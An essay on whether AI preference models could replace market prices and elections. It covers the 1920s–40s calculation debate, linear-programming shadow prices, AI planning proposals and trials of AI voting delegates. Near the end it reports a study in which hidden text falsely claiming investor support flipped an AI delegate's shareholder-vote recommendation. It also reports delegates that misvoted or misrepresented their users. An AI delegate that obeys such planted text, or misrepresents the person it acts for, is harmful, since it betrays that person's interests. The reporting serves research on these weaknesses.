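# Could AI-inferred preferences replace prices and votes?

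## What prices, votes and inferred preferences tell a society

Modern societies mostly use prices to decide who gets what and votes to decide common rules. Both methods collect very little information about each person. A shopper either buys or does not buy at the marked price, and a voter marks a ballot. Nobody records how badly the person wanted the thing, why she wanted it, or what she would have accepted instead.

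AI systems can now collect much more information about what people want. A model with access to someone's messages and purchases, or an hour of conversation with her, can produce a detailed account of what she seems to want and answer questions that nobody has asked her. Some people conclude that such accounts could replace prices and votes. In remarks quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, predicted that the planned economy would grow over three decades, because with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". Many economists answer that the knowledge a planner would need exists only because people buy and sell. Intermediate proposals would keep markets and elections but give them better information.

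### What a price does

Suppose a shop has two identical heaters and three people would like one. Ada would pay up to 10 for a heater, Ben up to 7 and Cleo up to 4. The shopkeeper knows none of these numbers and posts a price of 5. Ada and Ben, the two people who would pay the most, each buy one. The heaters are worth a total of 17 to them, the highest total possible, whereas a lottery among the three would give 14 on average. Any price between 4 and 7 would have the same result. None of the three had to report a number, give a reason or even know that the other two existed.

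Cleo learned from the price of 5 that other people had uses for the heaters worth at least that much to them. The price also gave her a reason to leave the heaters to them, since she would have had to pay 5 for something worth 4 to her. The same price gives a workshop that can build a heater for 3 a reason to build another. Once three heaters are for sale, the price has to fall below 4 before all of them sell, and Cleo then gets one.

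The shopkeeper can find a workable price by trial and error. If she starts at 3, all three people want to buy and one goes without. If she starts at 8, only Ada buys and one heater goes unsold. She can raise the price after a shortage and lower it after a surplus until it settles somewhere between 4 and 7, still without knowing what a heater is worth to anybody.

The numbers 10, 7 and 4 are each person's *willingness to pay*, the most money they would give up for something. It depends on income as well as desire. If Cleo is a pensioner in a cold flat and Ada wants a spare heater for the garage, Ada still buys the heater at a price of 5 and Cleo doesn't. With a posted price, heaters go to the right buyers only if the right buyers are those who would pay the most.

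Prices also leave out whatever nobody trades. Mises readily conceded this in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the most influential early case for calculating in money. Someone working out the profit of a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except to the extent that fewer tourists would come. Mises thought this was no great difficulty, because people can judge beauty or honour directly and consider that judgement alongside the sum in money. That seems right when one owner is deciding about one waterfall. When the people of a valley disagree about the waterfall, somebody has to combine their judgements, usually by a vote.

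### What a ballot records

Suppose three residents of the valley vote on the waterworks. Two mildly favour it because it would slightly lower their water bills. The third runs the guesthouse beside the falls and would lose her livelihood if it were built. The waterworks wins by two votes to one.

The count does not record the *intensity* of preferences, so a small saving weighs as much as a livelihood. It also omits voters' reasons. One of the two supporters may have voted yes because she believes the old pipes contain lead, and would change her mind if a test showed that they do not. Trade-offs are missing too. All three residents might have preferred a smaller waterworks with compensation for the guesthouse, but that option was not on the ballot. An election for a representative gives even less detail, because each voter makes a single choice covering taxes, schools, policing and everything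 else on which the candidates differ.

Some of this loss results from giving each person one ballot, which is valuable because a rich resident then counts for no more than a poor one. If voters could write down how strongly they felt, and the count gave weight to it, nearly everybody would write down the maximum, because they would lose nothing by exaggerating. A buyer who exaggerates has to pay, so prices reflect some of the intensity of people's preferences, but they also reflect wealth.

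The two methods can also work together, with individual market choices informing a collective decision. In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, the socialist economist Abba Lerner (1936) considered how a socialist state should decide how much to save and invest. He observed that consumers could use their votes, but that there was also the "even more democratic market mechanism". A state bank would pay interest to people who postponed their spending and charge those who brought it forward. The authorities could then judge the public's patience from the accounts and, if they wished, consider it when setting the rate of investment.

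### Stated, revealed and modelled preferences

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. It need not include how much more the person wants that option. Mises wrote that judgements of value "do not measure; they merely establish grades and scales", which is one reason adding up different people's wants is harder than it looks.

What people say they want is their *stated preference*, and what an observer infers from their choices is their *revealed preference*. Either can mislead. People can state a preference without giving anything up, so they describe the diet they would like to have. Choosing does require giving something up, but a choice shows only which of the available options a person preferred, given what they knew and could afford. Someone who buys cigarettes every morning may sincerely want to stop. Economists use the word *elicitation* for any procedure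 that gets people to reveal their preferences, whether by question, choice, bid or conversation.

A *preference model* here means an AI system's detailed, many-dimensional representation of what one person wants, inferred from behaviour, text or conversation. Unlike a file of past purchases, it makes predictions about options the person has never faced. A good one might have estimated the 10, the 7 and the 4 before the shop opened, and might also have included the facts about the cold flat and the garage. In the valley, it might have identified the smaller waterworks with compensation. These possibilities make the idea attractive, but a model's output is still a guess about someone, whereas Ben committed himself when he made his purchase.

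Some of what bears on a choice is never put into words or recorded. *Tacit knowledge*, a term associated with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words, such as a baker's sense of when the dough is ready. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, describes the knowledge on which an economy runs as "often tacit, frequently inarticulate, sometimes ephemeral, and usually contextual". On this view, data are what remains after people have interpreted their situation and acted, and they are an incomplete substitute for the knowledge itself.

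People may also have reasons to hide what they know. If the shopkeeper asks each customer what a heater is worth to them and charges whatever they answer, Ada will name something well below 10. If she instead gives the heaters away to whoever names the highest numbers, all three will name absurdly high ones. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns people's messages into an outcome and payments. It has *incentive compatibility* if telling the truth is each participant's best move. A fixed price of 5 is incentive compatible because Ben would lose by refusing a heater he values at 7, and Cleo would lose by accepting one she values at 4.

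Trial and error passes this test less well. If Ben knows that the shopkeeper cuts the price whenever a heater is left over, he may refuse to buy at 6 in the hope of paying 4.50. This is worth trying when there are only three buyers, but hardly worth it when there are thousands, because one refusal then barely moves the price.

### The calculation debate, 1920 to 1945

Whether an economy could do without market prices was an active political question in central Europe after the First World War, when socialist parties came to power in Vienna and, briefly, in Munich. The *calculation debate*, which began in 1920, was about whether an economy can allocate resources rationally without markets for the means of production (land, machines, raw materials). Much of the present argument about AI repeats arguments made in that debate.

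Otto Neurath, a Viennese economist and philosopher, provoked the socialist calculation debate. He had studied war economies and headed a section of the Austrian war ministry, and he proposed that a peacetime economy could also plan production and distribution without money or markets. Neurath denied that human welfare reduces to any single unit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy* explains. Planners would instead describe how people would live under each possible plan, including their food, housing, reading and illnesses, and people would judge directly which description they preferred. Of the early positions, this one is closest to the preference model, with a rich description in place of a single number.

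Mises replied that knowing what people want is the easy part. A community can decide without arithmetic that it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil. But to find the least wasteful way to produce the wine, it must compare the costs of land, presses and barrels in a common unit. Mises held that these things cannot have prices where nobody buys and sells them.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange then tried to separate prices from markets. His *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) gave the best-known version of the reply. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), a pro-Mises history, describes the plan. Households still buy consumer goods and choose their jobs, but the state owns the factories and a planning board sets the prices of what the factories use. For example, the board raises the price of steel when stocks run down and lowers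 it when they pile up. This is the same procedure the shopkeeper used with the heaters, and Mises Daily, a publication hostile to the scheme, credits it to the American economist Fred M. Taylor.

Factory managers also needed a rule for how much to make. Lange's first version matched the price of a good to its average cost, but Lerner argued that the rule should use *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a heater factory has idle equipment, so another heater would cost only 3 to make, although the average cost, including the equipment, is 6. Cleo would pay 4. Under Lange's rule the price is 6, so she doesn't buy the heater and the equipment stays idle, which Lerner called a social waste. Under Lerner's rule the factory makes the heater, even if its total revenue then falls short of its total costs.

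In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the facts a planner would need, because they are scattered and often short-lived observations, such as an idle machine, surplus stock or a half-empty cargo ship. Prices let people act on one another's observations without sharing them. If a source of tin fails, users of tin need only see that its price has risen to start using less. Makers of substitutes respond in turn, though hardly anyone knows the cause. Hayek did not deny that planners could use numbers of this kind. He wrote that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach an index of value to each scarce resource, much as later planners did with *shadow prices*, which come from optimisation rather than trade.

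Scholars have disputed who won ever since. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe two accounts of the debate. Prominent economists of the early postwar years held that Lange had answered Mises, because a board that adjusts prices step by step does not have to solve thousands of equations in advance. A school that formed in the 1980s replied that Lange had solved the wrong problem. It held that Mises and Hayek were asking how an economy adjusts when techniques and tastes keep changing, while Lange had described the point at which adjustment would stop. Cottrell and Cockshott reject both accounts and argue that modern computing makes planning workable. Boettke and his colleagues maintain that the problem cannot be solved even with AI.

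The later school has the better reading of Hayek, who wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". It is less fair to the socialists as a group, since Lerner himself had called Lange's scheme too static and asked which rules would work best in an economy that never reaches equilibrium. In the heater example, trial and error finds a suitable price as long as the three customers and their wants stay the same. In 1945 it was still unclear whether a board could keep up when they changed, and whether anyone under such a board would have the means and the motive to notice a new way of making heaters.

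### Markets, prices and the act of choosing

The question whether AI could replace "the market" runs together three changes that a society could make separately.

AI-inferred preferences could replace *markets*, in which independent owners buy and sell. Lange's plan replaced the markets for steel and machinery but kept prices. Inferred preferences could also replace *prices*, as Neurath wanted, so that no number sets the rate at which goods exchange. Or they could replace the *act of choosing*, so that something other than the person decides what she receives.

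Mises described a case of the last kind, a state that hands each citizen a bundle of coupons for specified goods. He noticed that choice and prices would both return as soon as people could trade what they were given. A beer drinker would swap his soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer. If one cigar came to trade for five cigarettes, an office that counted a cigar as three cigarettes would be cheating everyone it gave cigarettes to.

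AI makes further combinations possible. An *AI delegate*, an agent that bargains, buys or votes for one person, could do Cleo's shopping in an ordinary shop at ordinary prices. Markets and prices would remain, but software would do the choosing. A planning agency could instead use millions of preference models to forecast demand and direct the factories, while still letting Cleo pick what she likes from the shelf. A system that assigned heaters by inferred need, with no payment and no right of refusal, would eliminate markets, prices and choosing.

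An argument against one of these changes may not apply to another. Mises's objection concerns the pricing of presses and barrels, so it doesn't count against a delegate that shops for groceries. Accurate prediction of what Cleo will buy is good evidence that a delegate could shop for her, but very weak evidence that a ministry could run the heater factory.

Politics divides in a similar way. A country could keep its elections but let delegates cast the ballots, or it could have people cast every ballot and use preference models to work out which options to put to the vote. Having people make the choice themselves matters more in politics than in a shop. Cleo's purchase binds mainly Cleo, while a vote on the waterworks also binds the guesthouse owner who voted against it. She may reasonably want to know that her neighbours made the decision, and not a model of them.

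## The case for planning production from inferred demand

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's commentator on European economics, argued that AI could make a socialist planned economy workable. He thinks the usual assumption that AI will intensify capitalism may be a failure of imagination. In the extract in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he writes that planning "was never remotely realistic — until now".

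His central claim is that AI might make prices unnecessary as a source of information, because it could forecast people's wants and needs, and producers' abilities and costs, "better than market prices could ever summarise". Streetwise Professor quotes this claim in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* and disputes it, arguing that the information is created only when people trade.

The case starts from the premise that a preference model could reveal much more about what a person wants than a purchase does. With such a model for everybody, planners could estimate demand at prices nobody has charged and for goods nobody has yet made. Similar models of factories would estimate what each could produce and at what cost. As evidence that this is possible, Sandbu cites the unsettling success of algorithms that already predict individual behaviour.

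Some opponents of such planning accept part of the case for it. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from the Dutch pension manager APG, grants that AI could perhaps work out how many trousers and shoes people need today, who can make them most efficiently and from which materials. Its objection concerns products that nobody has invented yet.

### Lange's computer

The argument is older than AI. In 1936, Lange proposed that a planning board adjust prices by trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market*, an essay published in 1967, after his death, he argued that the trial and error was no longer necessary. If a board could write down the supply and demand equations for every good, a computer could solve them in less than a second.

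Lange regarded the market as an old computing device that solves the same equations slowly, by moving real prices up and down. These movements do damage, because every change in price makes some people richer and others poorer, and producers who respond to a high price often overshoot and cause a glut. A computer can try and discard wrong prices before anyone has planted or built anything.

He did not propose to close the shops. Socialist countries already sold most consumer goods through markets, and Lange wanted actual sales to confirm whatever the computer forecast. He also accepted that some problems might be too large for any machine. The computer's special advantage, he thought, lay in long-term investment, where present prices are a poor guide because the investment itself will change incomes, techniques and wants. Television factories created the demand for televisions. (APG uses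 the iPhone to make the same observation and draws the opposite conclusion, that only independent firms would have taken the risk.)

To solve the equations in advance, a board must know how much of each good people would buy at every possible price. Even Cockshott and Cottrell, both committed advocates of planning, dismissed as "far-fetched" the assumption that a board could know this, in *Economic planning, computers and labor values* (1999). Sandbu is in effect claiming that the assumption is no longer far-fetched.

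### Balancing millions of products

Cockshott and Cottrell designed a planning method that doesn't require perfect demand forecasts. Planners choose target quantities of final goods, and a computer program works out everything needed to make them. For example, making heaters takes steel, making steel takes electricity, and building power stations takes more steel. The program starts with the heaters, adds their direct inputs, then adds the inputs to those inputs, and so on until the additions become negligible. It then compares the totals with the labour and equipment available. If there isn't enough of either, the planners cut the targets and run the program again.

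The calculation has to cover every product because, without a market, factories can learn what to make only from central planners. Soviet planners tracked about 200,000 products out of some 24 million. Cockshott and Cottrell assumed a computer that performed 10 billion multiplications a second. For an economy of 10 million products, the textbook method of solving the equations would have taken that computer more than 3,000 years. But most products directly use only a small fraction of the others. With about 631 direct inputs for each product and an approximate answer, the time falls to about six seconds. Cockshott and Cottrell concluded that planners could prepare a new plan every week.

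That deals with the arithmetic of balancing a plan, but not of finding the best one, which Cockshott and Cottrell thought too demanding for an economy with millions of products. It also leaves open how planners choose the targets. For this, Cockshott and Cottrell kept a market in consumer goods. Workers earn tokens for hours of work and spend them in shops, where an authority adjusts each price until supply matches demand. Suppose a heater takes six hours of labour to make, including the labour in its steel and wiring, and the stock sells out at a price of nine tokens. People evidently want more heaters than the plan provided, so the next plan has more. If the price has to fall to four tokens, the next plan has fewer. The scheme keeps consumer prices but measures costs between factories in labour time instead of money.

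Labour time is a poor measure when something else is scarce. Cockshott and Cottrell imagine a commune that wants to build a dam and calculates that using half a dozen mechanical diggers and ten workers would take the least labour. Other communes have made the same calculation, so there are too few diggers, and the planning computer rejects the proposal. The commune applies again with fifty workers, picks and wheelbarrows. The computer detects the shortage, but the labour accounts did not show the commune that diggers were scarce, or show which dam would have benefited most from one. For that, planners would need a value for an hour of a digger's time.

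### How a plan generates its own prices

In 1939, the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich developed a way to calculate such values. His method, *linear programming*, finds the most valuable combination of outputs when resources are limited and each unit of output uses a fixed amount of each resource.

Suppose an economy makes only bread and shirts. A batch of bread takes one hour of labour and three hours of machine time. A batch of shirts takes two hours of each. The economy has 100 labour hours and 180 machine hours, and preference models estimate the value of a batch of bread at 3 and a batch of shirts at 4. With x batches of bread and y batches of shirts, the planners want to maximise 3x + 4y, subject to x + 2y ≤ 100 for labour and 3x + 2y ≤ 180 for machines. Neither x nor y can be negative.

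If the economy makes only bread, the machine hours run out at 60 batches, worth 180, and 40 labour hours go unused. If it makes only shirts, the labour hours run out at 50 batches, worth 200, and 80 machine hours go unused. A mixture can use up both. Subtracting x + 2y = 100 from 3x + 2y = 180 leaves 2x = 80, so x = 40 and y = 30, and the plan is worth 240. No other mixture needs testing, because a linear problem like this one always has a best plan at a corner, where two of the limits meet, and the only other corner is producing nothing.

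With one more labour hour, the best plan becomes 39.5 batches of bread and 30.75 of shirts, worth 241.5. The extra hour adds 1.5 to the plan's value, so the shadow price of labour is 1.5. An extra machine hour adds 0.5. At these prices, the inputs to each batch cost exactly what the batch is worth: 1.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 3 for bread and (2 × 1.5) + (2 × 0.5) = 4 for shirts.

Machines have a price in this small economy even though nobody buys or sells them, which Mises had held to be impossible. A factory manager can use that price to make decisions without seeing the rest of the plan. Suppose an engineer offers her a device that saves one labour hour but takes up two machine hours. The labour hour is worth 1.5 and the two machine hours are worth 1 in total, so she should install it. Somebody still has to provide the techniques, the stocks and the values of 3 and 4, because the method cannot supply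 them.

The value of bread is the kind of figure that AI would infer. The results for three different values, with shirts still at 4, are:

| Inferred value of bread | Batches of bread | Batches of shirts | Value of plan | Shadow price of a labour hour | Shadow price of a machine hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 240 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 320 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 60 | 0 | 420 | 0 | 2.33 |

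Suppose the models estimate the value of bread at 3 when people value it at 5. The factories still make the right amounts of bread and shirts, so checking only the output would not reveal the error. But the shadow prices are badly wrong. At the correct ones, the engineer's device saves 0.5 and costs 3, so the manager should have refused it. The planners may also have spent the year training workers when they should have been building machines.

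In this example the plan stays the same for any value of bread between 2 and 6, so even quite large errors in the inferred value may not affect it. But the shadow prices change whenever that value does, so even small errors affect them. A planned economy can therefore have prices for machines without having markets for them, but the accuracy of those prices depends on the accuracy of the inferred values.

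At a value of 7 the economy makes no shirts, which no real population would want. This result comes from giving the sixtieth batch of bread the same value as the first. A usable preference model would have to estimate how fast people's interest in bread falls as they get more of it, and how that depends on what else they have. This is much harder than estimating a single value for bread.

### Automating production while people keep shopping

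One way to get the values is to let people keep buying things. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies Kantorovich's method to an economy in which AI does all the production and management. Goods that consumers buy have market prices, while goods that only producers use, such as car engines, have shadow prices.

McAllester restates Kantorovich's theorem for this economy. No small change can improve a plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Bread and shirts both break even when bread is worth 3. When bread is worth 7, a batch of shirts would use machine time worth 4.67 but bring in only 4, so the shirt factory stays shut. A central computer and profit-seeking AI agents could therefore arrive at the same production plan.

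The theorem describes a stopping point but not how the economy would get there. A plan that passes the test may still be worse than some very different plan. Consumer prices also change as output changes, so the system would have to keep measuring them. McAllester leaves open whether an automated economy that maximised consumption at market prices would continue to serve people well as it evolved.

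This design does not require inferred preferences. It replaces prices between producers but keeps consumer prices, and people direct production by what they buy. McAllester compares this to voting, with the obvious problem that the rich have more votes. He suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, then sets the question of fairness aside.

*Max* (Parson 2020) also lets consumers choose what to buy. Parson, a law professor, imagines an AI called Max with unlimited computing power and asks what "running the economy" would mean. He doesn't want Max telling people what to eat or wear, partly for reasons of liberty and partly because he suspects that Max could keep up with their preferences only by watching them choose freely. Goods would still be scarce, so shoppers would still have budgets and face prices.

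Parson considers three versions. Quantity Max tells each firm what inputs it will receive and what it must deliver, so prices between producers disappear. Even if its calculations were perfect, managers could still cut quality or skim off materials where Max couldn't monitor them. Price Max keeps prices but sets them all itself, including those of consumer goods, instead of leaving them to bargaining. Firms keep their profits, so a manager who wastes less steel earns more. To set prices correctly, Price Max would need the information that trade now generates or a close substitute, and Parson calls data the weakest link in the whole scheme.

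He prefers Pigovian Max, which replaces neither kind of price. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max then adds a tax or subsidy for the effects on everybody else, which both parties see before they commit. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxes of this kind. Max would charge the waterworks company for the loss of the waterfall. Estimating such effects seems the most promising use of preference models in any of these designs. Nobody trades the view of a waterfall, so there is no market price to use instead of an estimate of what it is worth to people.

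### Planning without consumer prices

In *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services* (2021), Samothrakis proposes also removing consumer prices, but only for necessities. The state would deliver basic goods directly to citizens, and a market would supply everything else.

Each citizen belongs to a *profile*, a list of goods and quantities. Software would learn the profiles from people's buying habits, answers to questions, votes or some combination of these. In the paper's imaginary village, 800 people have a profile with 3 units of milk and 0.1 of butter, and 500 have one with 2 units of milk and 0.2 of butter, so the village must supply 3,400 units of milk and 180 of butter. Each unit of butter takes 2 units of milk to make, so the dairy needs another 360 units of milk. The village also needs the inputs for making butter churns.

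Citizens and factories report to the planner every day, and a computer recalculates the plan every night. Factories report how the inputs they need change with output, because making twice as much cheese may not take twice as much milk. A plan's score depends only on the combination of profile and good that it serves worst, so plenty of milk for one group cannot make up for a lack of butter in another.

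A Human Progress article hostile to AI planning describes Samothrakis's scheme as a network of data hubs and reinforcement-learning schedulers, programs that would learn by trial and reward what to produce and when. In simpler experiments in 2021, Samothrakis used invented data and had a desktop computer solve the production equations repeatedly, without a learning scheduler. Each solution took less than 20 seconds with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is manageable, but the experiments did not test whether software can learn what people want.

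Samothrakis accepts that Hayek's question of how a planner would know what to produce is still serious. He answers that most people have similar basic wants, such as food, shelter, electricity and health care, and that their consumption changes slowly enough for machine learning to forecast it. This argument is more convincing for milk than for jackets, and he limits the plan accordingly. He leaves scarce goods, and goods people want because they are scarce, to the market, which he also expects to supply new products.

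The profiles are also much coarser than the preference models Sandbu's argument requires. The speed tests used 200 profiles. Samothrakis thinks a separate profile for each person would make the system brittle, since any error in production would lead to complaints. He would leave room for individual taste by delivering goods people can adapt, such as ingredients and recipes instead of ready meals.

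Without consumer prices, the planners also lose a way of finding their mistakes. If McAllester's system makes too much bread, the bread doesn't sell, and its price falls. But a villager who receives more butter than she wants can't show this by buying less. The planners learn of the error only if she reports it, and she may prefer to keep the butter and swap it for something else. Samothrakis lists his assumption that everyone cooperates with the plan as a limitation. If AI moved beyond price information altogether, as Sandbu suggests it could, the problem would extend from butter to everything people buy.

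## The case for AI systems that speak for voters

The case for AI in politics looks easier to make than the case for planning, because elections are infrequent and a ballot conveys so little. Someone with too much butter in Samothrakis's imaginary village can report it the same day, whereas a citizen who dislikes a law may have to wait years for an election. A preference model would have to do what market prices do to run the heater factory well, but it would only have to convey more than a ballot does to improve on it as a source of information.

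### The ballot as a lossy bottleneck

Bruce Schneier, a scholar of public-interest technology, and Tantum Collins, an AI researcher, call the ballot a *lossy bottleneck*, a term from information theory for a channel that loses part of the message. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, a 2023 essay, Schneier compares voting to ordering from a menu. A diner could describe her tastes to the chef at length, and the chef could cook many dishes that aren't on the menu. But a busy kitchen has no time for this, so she picks from a few dozen standard dishes. Voters also have detailed views, but they pick from perhaps two to five parties.

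An AI system with a detailed account of each citizen's views could talk with everyone at length. Schneier imagines a future phone that has learned its owner's wishes and "continually votes in your name" on issues large and small. He calls this science fiction and says nobody knows how to get there from present institutions. He adds that the privacy problems are considerable and that people must still deliberate themselves.

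Collins makes the case at greater length in *Democracy on Mars 3*, which imagines settlers designing a government from scratch. An AI system could talk with each voter about the reasons and trade-offs that the valley's ballot left out. Collins also objects to the power of whoever writes the ballot, since even a perfectly informed voter can't choose a smaller waterworks if it isn't listed. In his most radical design, each citizen has an AI representative with equal bargaining power, and the representatives negotiate with one another and write the laws.

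Politicians already learn more about voters than ballots tell them, through polls, letters and public meetings. Collins replies that this information doesn't bind anyone, and that dictators run polls too. The information also comes from a skewed sample of voters. Kosters, in *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, cites survey data in which only 9% of Americans had attended a public meeting about a local issue in the past year. A study of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns found that participants were more likely to be older, to be male and to own their homes. A cheap and accurate AI delegate would do the most for people who don't currently voice their views.

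### One listener or millions of agents

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a simpler idea in a 2024 interview, which Confino (2024) reported in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*. In his thought experiment, an AI talks with each person for a couple of hours about their values, then works out what would be best overall, even though it can't always please everyone. He returned to the idea at the TED conference in April 2025, saying that AI could talk to everybody on earth and learn "the collective value preference" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He preferred this to having a small elite in a room make the decisions.

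Altman was talking about how AI systems should behave, not about taxes or waterworks. His example was OpenAI's image generator. The company had set limits on what the generator would draw, found that users wanted looser ones, and loosened them. OpenAI chose what to ask, interpreted the answers and decided what to do about them, though its decision may well have been right. Its users are not an electorate, and Altman did not offer a rule in either interview for deciding whose values should give way when they conflict. OpenAI had earlier looked for more formal methods. In 2023 it funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI, as Moats and Ganguly (2025) recount in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*.

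In 2018, César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, introduced *augmented democracy*, which would instead give every citizen their own software agent. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places the idea between representative and direct democracy. Parties bundle many proposals, which spares voters the effort of judging each one but forces them to accept the whole bundle. An agent could save voters the same effort and still judge each proposal separately.

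This differs from electing a single AI politician, which voters have shown little interest in doing. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate campaigning as an "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

### Predicting how a person would choose

How strongly a trial supports these proposals depends on what the AI did. The AI may have predicted people's choices without involving them, acted as a delegate or adviser they could correct, or drafted statements for them to judge.

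In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested how well large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, could predict people's policy choices. They used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers compared pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The volunteers made 8,719 choices, an average of about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the choices of each remaining volunteer from a short description giving age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The best model, Llama 2, was right about 77% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

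A harder benchmark is the *bundle rule*, which assumes that people always choose the policy of the candidate who shares their political leaning. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing volunteers choosing policies from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time, and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also did better than chance when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, so they had evidently learned more than party loyalty.

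But in this test a model was given only the short description of each volunteer. It predicted what people of that kind tend to choose, whereas Schneier and Collins have in mind a much more detailed model of one citizen.

The same predictions can help a small survey estimate the views of a larger group. The choices of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the 67 policies were with the whole group. When the researchers added predictions for about 50 more people, the share of variation explained rose to around 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The predictions therefore help most when very few people have answered, which is useful to a pollster but less reassuring if the predictions are to count as votes.

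All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and graduates more accurately than other people. Errors that are equally common on both sides tend to shrink a majority without reversing it, but uneven errors can change the result. Suppose 48 liberals support a measure and 52 conservatives oppose it. A model that correctly predicts 80% of the liberals and 65% of the conservatives will count about 57 votes in favour, so the measure will pass even though most people oppose it.

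Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of augmented democracy. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The uneven errors may persist in newer models, because some people leave far more text than others for models to learn from. The study only compared predictions with choices the volunteers had already made, and did not replace anyone's vote.

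In later work, models take part in group decisions rather than only predicting people's answers. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, count a digital representative as successful if the group reaches the same outcome with it as it would have reached with the person. They found that they could train language models to stand in for people in a search for consensus. Their standard is demanding in a small group but far too easy in a national election if applied to one agent at a time, because a single vote almost never changes the result and an agent that voted at random would nearly always pass. An election test would have to replace many voters at once. Gudiño-Rosero has extended the approach to political parties, building agents from the records of Swiss lawmakers and having those of the same party deliberate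 with one another.

### Delegates that people can correct

A citizen could instruct an agent herself and check what it does, instead of relying on a prediction made without her knowledge. Kosters wants such an agent to remain a "delegate on a leash", with logs the citizen can inspect and decisions she has to confirm.

The political scientist Andy Hall tried this with about thirty Stanford undergraduates, as he and two colleagues describe in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing the purpose of the vote. Each student then explained their views in class to a personal agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agents voted on the same proposals and matched their students 62% of the time.

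That is only slightly better than tossing a coin, although two agents got all ten right. One of the students they represented had asked her agent for the questions on which she would probably be hardest to predict. The other had told his agent to argue with his answers. With so few students, luck may explain much of their success, but it suggests that the quality of the interview matters. Some mismatches may have occurred because students often weren't sure what they thought.

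A week later Hall put the agents in a mock legislature. Each had 100 tokens and could buy or sell votes on three contested proposals, and the students could watch but not intervene. One agent traded shrewdly, selling its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spending the proceeds on the others. Another voted against all of its student's preferences. A third conceded the proposal its student cared about most. Many agents paid for votes that were already going their way.

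The agents had learned which way their students leaned, but mostly not how strongly they felt or which trade-offs they would accept. Ballots omit the same information, and supplying it was supposed to be a delegate's main advantage. Both exercises tested replacement by letting AI cast the votes, but the results had no practical consequences.

Habermolt, a larger trial, is a website open to the public where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that by May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Each agent interviews its user and keeps written notes. It periodically checks the open debates and joins those its notes seem to cover. In each debate, the agent writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the proposed consensus statements. A voting rule then combines all the rankings to pick a winner.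 Users can change anything their agent has written.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked alone than when they first interviewed the user on the topic. On a scale where identical texts score 1, average similarity was 0.745 without the interview and 0.649 with it. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more unusual views. Still, the most likely explanation is that an agent with little information about its user's views falls back on what a language model would say anyway. A debate among a hundred such agents would look like broad participation but contain far fewer than a hundred points of view.

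Users could have caught this, but few tried. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site's own system and had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one, even though the site emailed users each week about an action that might have misrepresented them. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, but people who had stopped paying attention would also have revised nothing, so silence is weak evidence of approval. Habermolt replaces almost all of the user's participation, but its conclusions are not binding.

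A delegate also has to read proposals written by people who want its vote. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall describes training an agent on his views about corporate governance and giving it a politically charged Microsoft shareholder proposal. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. He then added text that human readers couldn't see, falsely claiming that major investors supported the proposal, and the agent switched its recommendation to yes. One successful attack doesn't show how often others would work, and Hall notes that newer models often detect hidden text. But once many people use similar delegates, a campaign has good reason to test its wording on the most popular models before publishing it.

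People already use AI for political advice. Hall and his colleagues estimate that one in five Americans has asked ChatGPT for it. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 election campaign, using sets of beliefs that matched particular parties' positions. It found that neither system gave reliable guidance. Voters can ignore bad advice if they recognise it.

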